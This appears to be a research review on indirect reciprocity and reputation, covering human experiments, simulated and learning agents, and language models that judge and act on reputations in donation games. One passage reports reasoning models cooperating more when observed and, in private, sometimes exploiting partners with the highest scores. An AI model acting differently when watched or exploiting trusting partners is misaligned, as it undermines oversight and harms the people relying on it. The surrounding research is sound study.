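Experiments on indirect reciprocity have mostly tested how people judge the person who helps or refuses. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* (Milinski, 2016) reviews an early experiment in which 80 Swiss students, playing under pseudonyms, could pay 2 francs to give another player 4. In seven of the eight groups, the players who received money had been more helpful on average than those who received none.

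A later experiment by Milinski and colleagues tested whether people excuse justified refusals. Each group had six ordinary players and one who, on secret instructions, never helped anyone. Under the standing rule, refusing this player should not harm a donor's reputation. But the other players refused to help donors who had refused this player almost as often as image scoring predicts. Milinski suggests that standing requires more information than people usually have.

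More recent evidence gives more support to justified refusal. In *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity*, Yamamoto, Okada and Suzuki (2025) collected 1,850 responses in Japan to stories about a restaurant, in which Bob asks his colleague Alice to cover his night shift. The 18 versions varied whether Alice agreed or refused, and whether the story gave each of them a good reputation, a bad one or none. Each participant read one version and rated how reliable, likeable and approachable Alice was.

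The ratings fell into three groups, which Yamamoto and colleagues labelled good, neutral and bad. The table shows which group Alice ended up in.

| Alice's reputation before | Helps Bob | Refuses a good or neutral Bob | Refuses a bad Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | good | neutral | good |
| neutral | good | bad | neutral |
| bad | neutral | bad | bad |

Helping raises the donor's reputation by one step unless it is already at the highest level, and refusing lowers it by one step unless the recipient is bad. A good donor can therefore refuse a bad recipient and stay good, as the leading eight require. But participants also approved of helping a bad recipient, which strict norms such as stern judging condemn.

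These results can be reconciled with Milinski's. If Alice is neutral, she stays neutral if she refuses to help a bad Bob but becomes good if she helps him. Players who prefer to help those with the best reputations would then favour someone who had helped the defector over someone who had refused, even if they didn't think the refusal was wrong.

No participant rated Alice both before and after her decision, so the steps come from comparing participants' ratings with the reputation the story had given her. Participants may have averaged what they knew of her past with what she had just done, and they might treat a longer series of actions differently.

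Yamamoto and colleagues then simulated a population that uses this rule, with b = 3 and c = 1. When 2% of attempts to help failed and new players with random strategies entered at a rate of 2%, players who helped everyone except those with bad reputations took over, and nearly all donors helped. With 5% failures and 1% newcomers, the most common strategy was to help only neutral recipients, and the cooperation rate stayed at about one third.

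Like other graded scores, gradual updating protects Bea from a single misjudgement but lets Alice refuse every second good recipient and still receive help. The simulated players could not exploit this because they decided whom to help without considering their own reputations.

### Judging someone by a refusal

Under recipient image scoring, observers should think worse of Carol when they see someone refuse to help her. Whether people actually judge others this way is an open empirical question, says Tham, who led the study of that rule, according to Kobe University.

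The Virtuous Victim effect seems to be evidence against the idea that people think worse of someone who has been treated badly, but most of the stories are not a fair test. In one, Gabrielle steals Sarah's iPad because she wants it, so the theft reveals nothing about her opinion of Sarah. The story about a verbal attack is more relevant, because the attacker condemns the target for owning a gun. Participants did not adopt this opinion, and rated the target 0.52 points more moral than a gun owner who had not been attacked.

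In Dawtry and colleagues' meta-analysis, the study closest to a refusal had 218 participants, some of whom watched players exclude someone from an online ball game. Those who watched rated the excluded player about 0.26 standard deviations better, although the 95% interval just reaches zero. This also suggests sympathy, but these observers could see that the exclusion was unfair. Observers have more reason to be suspicious of Carol when a respectable person turns her down and they don't know why.

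The restaurant story could test this directly if participants rated Bob after Alice's decision. Yamamoto and colleagues report that participants saw Bob as neutral when the story gave no information about him, but they analyse only how opinions of Alice changed. If people follow recipient image scoring, they should think less of an unknown Bob after Alice refuses him than after she helps him. If they forgive refused recipients, they should think better of a Bob known for never covering anyone's shifts after Alice, whom everyone respects, refuses him.

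## How do artificial agents assign and forgive reputations?

Researchers have run many donation games between artificial agents that follow programmed strategies, learn from experience, or are built on large language models. None of the leading experiments tests the forgiving recipient rule. In nearly all of them, agents judge only the donor, and forgiveness means pardoning the donor or helping a recipient despite a bad record.

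### Programmed agents that forgive

*Generosity and the Emergence of Forgiveness in the Donation Game* (Griffiths and Oren, 2023) simulated 100 agents that used image scoring with scores from −5 to 5. Each agent kept its own scores for the others, and interacting never changed the recipient's score. Errors aside, an agent with a score of −5 could return to 0 only by helping five times in view of the same observer.

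They compared two kinds of leniency. Under generosity, every agent had the same small chance of being lenient, at most 5%, whoever the other agent was. Under forgiveness, the chance depended on the other agent's score s and on an inherited level of forgiveness f, which evolved:

chance of forgiving = e^((s − 5)/f)

For the most forgiving agents, with f = 1.67, the chance of forgiving is 30% at a score of 3, 5% at 0 and less than 1% at −3. The paper's text gives about 50% at 0, which does not fit its formula. A donor could forgive by helping someone it would normally refuse, or an observer could forgive by overlooking a refusal.

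Generosity raised average payoffs when there were errors, although it had done little for the leading eight with two labels. Forgiving donors also raised payoffs, but less than generosity did. Forgiving observers made hardly any difference when agents saw only 80% of interactions, perhaps because overlooking refusals makes scores less accurate.

Griffiths and Oren had expected forgiveness to do better than generosity, because it favours agents with mostly good records. They suggest that it did worse because agents with negative scores almost never receive it. Some of those agents may have lost points only through justified refusals. Donors also lost little by being lenient in these simulations, because the recipient's benefit (b) was ten times what the donor gave up (c).

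### Learning to act under a fixed rule

Other agents learn whether helping is worthwhile. In Q-learning, an agent estimates the long-run reward from each action in each situation and usually chooses the action with the highest estimate. A reward one round from now counts γ times as much as the same reward now, where γ, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1.

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) proved in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* that Q-learners can sustain the cooperative strategy of any of the leading eight norms if they always know each other's reputations and the discount factor γ exceeds the cost-to-benefit ratio c/b. In simulations, agents that began by always refusing to help learned each of the eight strategies. The norms stayed fixed, and only donors' reputations changed under them.

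Their condition means that losing b in the next round must outweigh saving c now. Donors would need more patience if refused recipients were forgiven. Suppose Alice is equally likely to be the donor or the recipient in each round, as in Murase and Hilbe's model. With forgiveness, a bad reputation makes her lose b only if she is the recipient in the next round, so she helps if γb/2 > c. Without forgiveness, the bad reputation can last longer, and she helps if γb/(2 − γ) > c. When b = 3c, γ has to exceed 2/3 with forgiveness and 1/2 without it.

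Learners also have to link the help they receive to an earlier action. In *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* (2024), the agents credit it to their most recent action as donor. Under a forgiving recipient rule, this would sometimes reward cheating, because an agent that refused someone, went without help once and then received help would credit that help to its refusal. Between two turns as donor, it would receive b/2 on average after refusing and b after helping, so it would learn to refuse whenever b was less than 2c.

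### Learning to judge

In *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Yao and colleagues, 2025), agents learn the rule for judging as well. The method, Learning with Reputation Reward (LR2), places 400 agents on a grid. Each agent uses one neural network to decide whether to cooperate with its four neighbours and another to rate them. The second network learns to give ratings that influence the neighbours in ways that benefit the agent, with a penalty for disagreeing with other raters.

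A reputation is a running average of ratings, so a defector can repair its reputation by cooperating until new ratings outweigh the old ones. At the end of training, defectors had reputations below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, while cooperators averaged about 0.75 even in the hardest game that Ren and colleagues examined closely.

When an agent's reputation is low, LR2 also reduces the payoff that the agent learns from. The table shows the size of this effect in two prisoner's dilemmas, which are equivalent to donation games where both players decide at the same time.

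| Method | Cooperation at b = 11c | Cooperation at b ≈ 4.3c |
|---|---|---|
| no reputations | 0% | 0% |
| reputations visible, payoffs unchanged | 95% | 0% |
| LR2 | 100% | 98% |

The middle row is closest to the models of indirect reciprocity, in which a bad reputation hurts an agent only because others refuse to help it. But each agent on the grid takes the same action towards all four neighbours, so it can punish a bad neighbour only by also defecting against the good ones. The failure at b ≈ 4.3c is therefore weak evidence against cooperation based on refusing to help bad recipients.

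In *The Reciprocity Gradient*, Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) leave payoffs unchanged and allow selective refusal. One agent learns while the others follow fixed rules, including versions of simple standing and stern judging. The donor chooses how much to give, and the recipient then sends a signal between 0 and 1 about the donor. The signal enters the donor's record, which later donors use. The recipient's own record stays the same.

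Helping pays off only after a signal affects the donor's reputation and that reputation affects later partners' decisions. Standard learning methods struggle to trace a reward back through these steps. Lin and colleagues' learner first uses public observations to model how the other agents act and send signals. It then calculates how a small change in its own behaviour would affect its total payoff through all these steps.

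In the most demanding setting, the learner met one agent that always refused to help and another that helped more when both it and its partner had good reputations. The learner earned 99% of the full-cooperation benchmark, while LR2 learned to give almost nothing. When each pair met only once, so helping could be rewarded only through reputation, the learner earned only 79% of the benchmark and sent the same signal about everyone.

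The learner had also learned to benefit from judging others, since praising the second agent made that agent more helpful. The evolutionary models exclude this because everyone in them applies the same assessment rule. A similar problem arises when recipients write the records, because if Alice justifiably refuses to help Bob, he has little reason to report that her refusal was justified.

Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a method called COOPER on groups of ten agents in *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning*. Each agent rates every other agent from −1 to 1 and shares its ratings with its neighbours in a network. After an interaction, it revises its rating of its partner based on what both did in their last two encounters. A recipient's reputation can therefore change. After refusing to cooperate with Bob, Alice could revise her rating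 of him and share the new rating with her neighbours.

The agents learn how to make these revisions from game payoffs alone. Song and colleagues report that shared norms and cooperation emerged together in several kinds of network when all the agents used COOPER. But the study let the agents learn the rule instead of assigning them forgiving and unforgiving versions, so the results do not isolate the effect of forgiveness.

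### Language models as judges

Language models learn ways of judging helping and refusing from their training. Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, gave 21 models 43,200 short stories in which a donor helped or refused someone with a good or bad reputation, and asked the models to label the donor good or bad.

Nearly all the models judged it good to help recipients with good reputations and bad to refuse them. Most also judged it good to help recipients with bad reputations, but their judgments of refusing them varied widely.

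Pires and colleagues then simulated 100 players who adopted a model's verdicts. Each player could always help, always refuse, or help only recipients with a good reputation. The table shows how often players helped when they all held the same opinion of each player, with b = 5c and errors of 1%.

| Norm | Helping a bad recipient | Refusing a bad recipient | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| stern judging | bad | good | 96% |
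| simple standing | good | good | 75% |
| image scoring | good | bad | 51% |
| shunning | bad | bad | 24% |

Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging. Claude 3.5 Haiku was close to image scoring, and most model families moved from image scoring towards simple standing as their models became newer and larger. GPT-4o also resembled simple standing, but its judgments led to low cooperation because it sometimes gave good reputations to donors who refused to help good recipients.

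With private opinions, Claude 3.5 Haiku's norm still produced a moderate amount of cooperation, but Llama 3.3 70B's produced almost none, the same weakness that stern judging has in the evolutionary models. When Pires and colleagues told models that their goal was to maximise cooperation, the models they tested moved towards image scoring. Image scoring is useful when opinions are private but does much worse than stern judging when they are shared.

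The verdicts also varied with the names in the stories, which suggested different genders and cultural backgrounds, but they varied more with the situation. The evolutionary models treat misjudgements as random, but if a judge is biased against Bea, forgiving her after a refusal may help only until the judge next assesses her.

These models all date from early 2025 or earlier, and even versions within the same family differed greatly, so the results may not apply to current models. In *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied judgements in larger groups. In their theory, a good player should help if everyone else in the group is good and refuse if exactly one is bad. Language models favoured punishment more when they had more social information, but did not fully follow this rule.

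Neither study has a model judge the recipient again. Researchers could easily adapt Pires and colleagues' stories for this by asking the model whether the person who was refused is now good or bad.

### Language models that act on reputations

A model may judge sensibly but act differently when its own payoff is at stake. In *SODE* (2026), Jung, Oh and colleagues tested five small open-weight models in single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. They gave each partner a score from −5 to 5 and a matching history, and told the model that its choice would be either public or anonymous.

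| Type of model | Extra cooperation with high-scoring partners | Extra cooperation in public | Cooperation without a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| reasoning | 53 points | 12 points | 60% |
| instruction-tuned | 37 points | 4 points | 20% |

The first two columns are differences in percentage points. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, responded more to reputation and to being observed. In private, though, they sometimes defected more against partners with a score of 5 than against those with a score of 4, perhaps to exploit partners they expected to cooperate. The scores followed a fixed image-scoring rule, and the models never assigned any themselves. Each test lasted only one round, so it could not show how a bad reputation recovers.

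In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents judge each other over several rounds. After each interaction, the recipient posts a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. Later donors read these messages and interpret them without a fixed rule for who is good. A donor with a bad record therefore has to earn better messages, and its recovery depends on how much weight others give them.

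The table shows how often agents helped, averaged over five runs. Partners never met again, and the agents knew of no fixed final round.

| Model | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% |
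| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

Agents gradually stopped helping an agent that always refused to help. Replacing the messages with a signal of 0 or 1 sharply reduced cooperation unless the agents knew which number was good, and several models did worse than with messages even when they knew. This may be partly because messages, unlike a 0 or 1, can explain an action.

Each agent was the donor only four times per run, which left little time to lose a reputation and recover it. The game also could not show any effect of forgiving refused recipients, because agents alternated between the two roles. Suppose they used two labels and one of the leading eight norms. After cheating, Alice would be the recipient next and then the donor again. She would be refused help exactly once, whether the community forgave her upon that refusal or only after she helped someone. Ed would never get help under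 either rule, because he would cheat again before each turn as recipient.

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025) describes another system, in which agents choose whether to gossip about a partner and whom to tell. News of a refusal would then reach agents at different times, or not at all, so a forgiving rule would lose the advantage of changing everyone's opinion at once.

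Messages can also help an agent tell mistakes from cheating. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026), agents play repeatedly with the same partner, and some intended moves fail. Letting agents with a neutral persona exchange messages raised their chance of returning to cooperation after both players had defected from 9% to 22%. This is direct reciprocity, so it does not test a reputation rule, but it suggests a way to avoid the trade-off in the two-label models, where Bea and Alice face the same penalty.

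### Testing the forgiving recipient rule

The studies differ in who judges and how a bad reputation recovers, but none compares forgiving and unforgiving recipient rules.

| Study | Who judges | Rule for judging | Can a recipient's reputation change? | How a bad reputation recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Griffiths and Oren | each observer | image scoring, with evolved forgiveness | no | one point for each act of help |
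| Geng and colleagues | the whole community | fixed | no | as the norm prescribes |
| Ren and colleagues | neighbours | learned | only through its own action, since both players act | new ratings outweigh old ones |
| Lin and colleagues | the recipient | fixed, except for one learner | no | better signals |
| Song and colleagues | partners, with gossip | learned | yes, in principle | depends on the learned rule |
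| Pires and colleagues | a language model | absorbed in training | no | an action the model approves of |
| Jung and colleagues | the researchers | image scoring | no | not tested |
| Zhu and colleagues | the recipient | open to interpretation | no | better messages |

A direct test would assign roles at random and run the same agents with forgiving and unforgiving recipient rules, varying b/c, the error rate and whether records are shared or private. With shared records and rare errors, the models predict that forgiveness undermines cooperation when b is between c and 2c. When b is above 2c, they predict that forgiveness reduces the damage from errors by at most a sixth if agents misjudge recipients as often as they misjudge donors. With private records and everyone watching, they predict that forgiveness makes stern judging stable when b is between 2c and 6c, and that stern judging is never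 stable if recipients' reputations are not revised at all.
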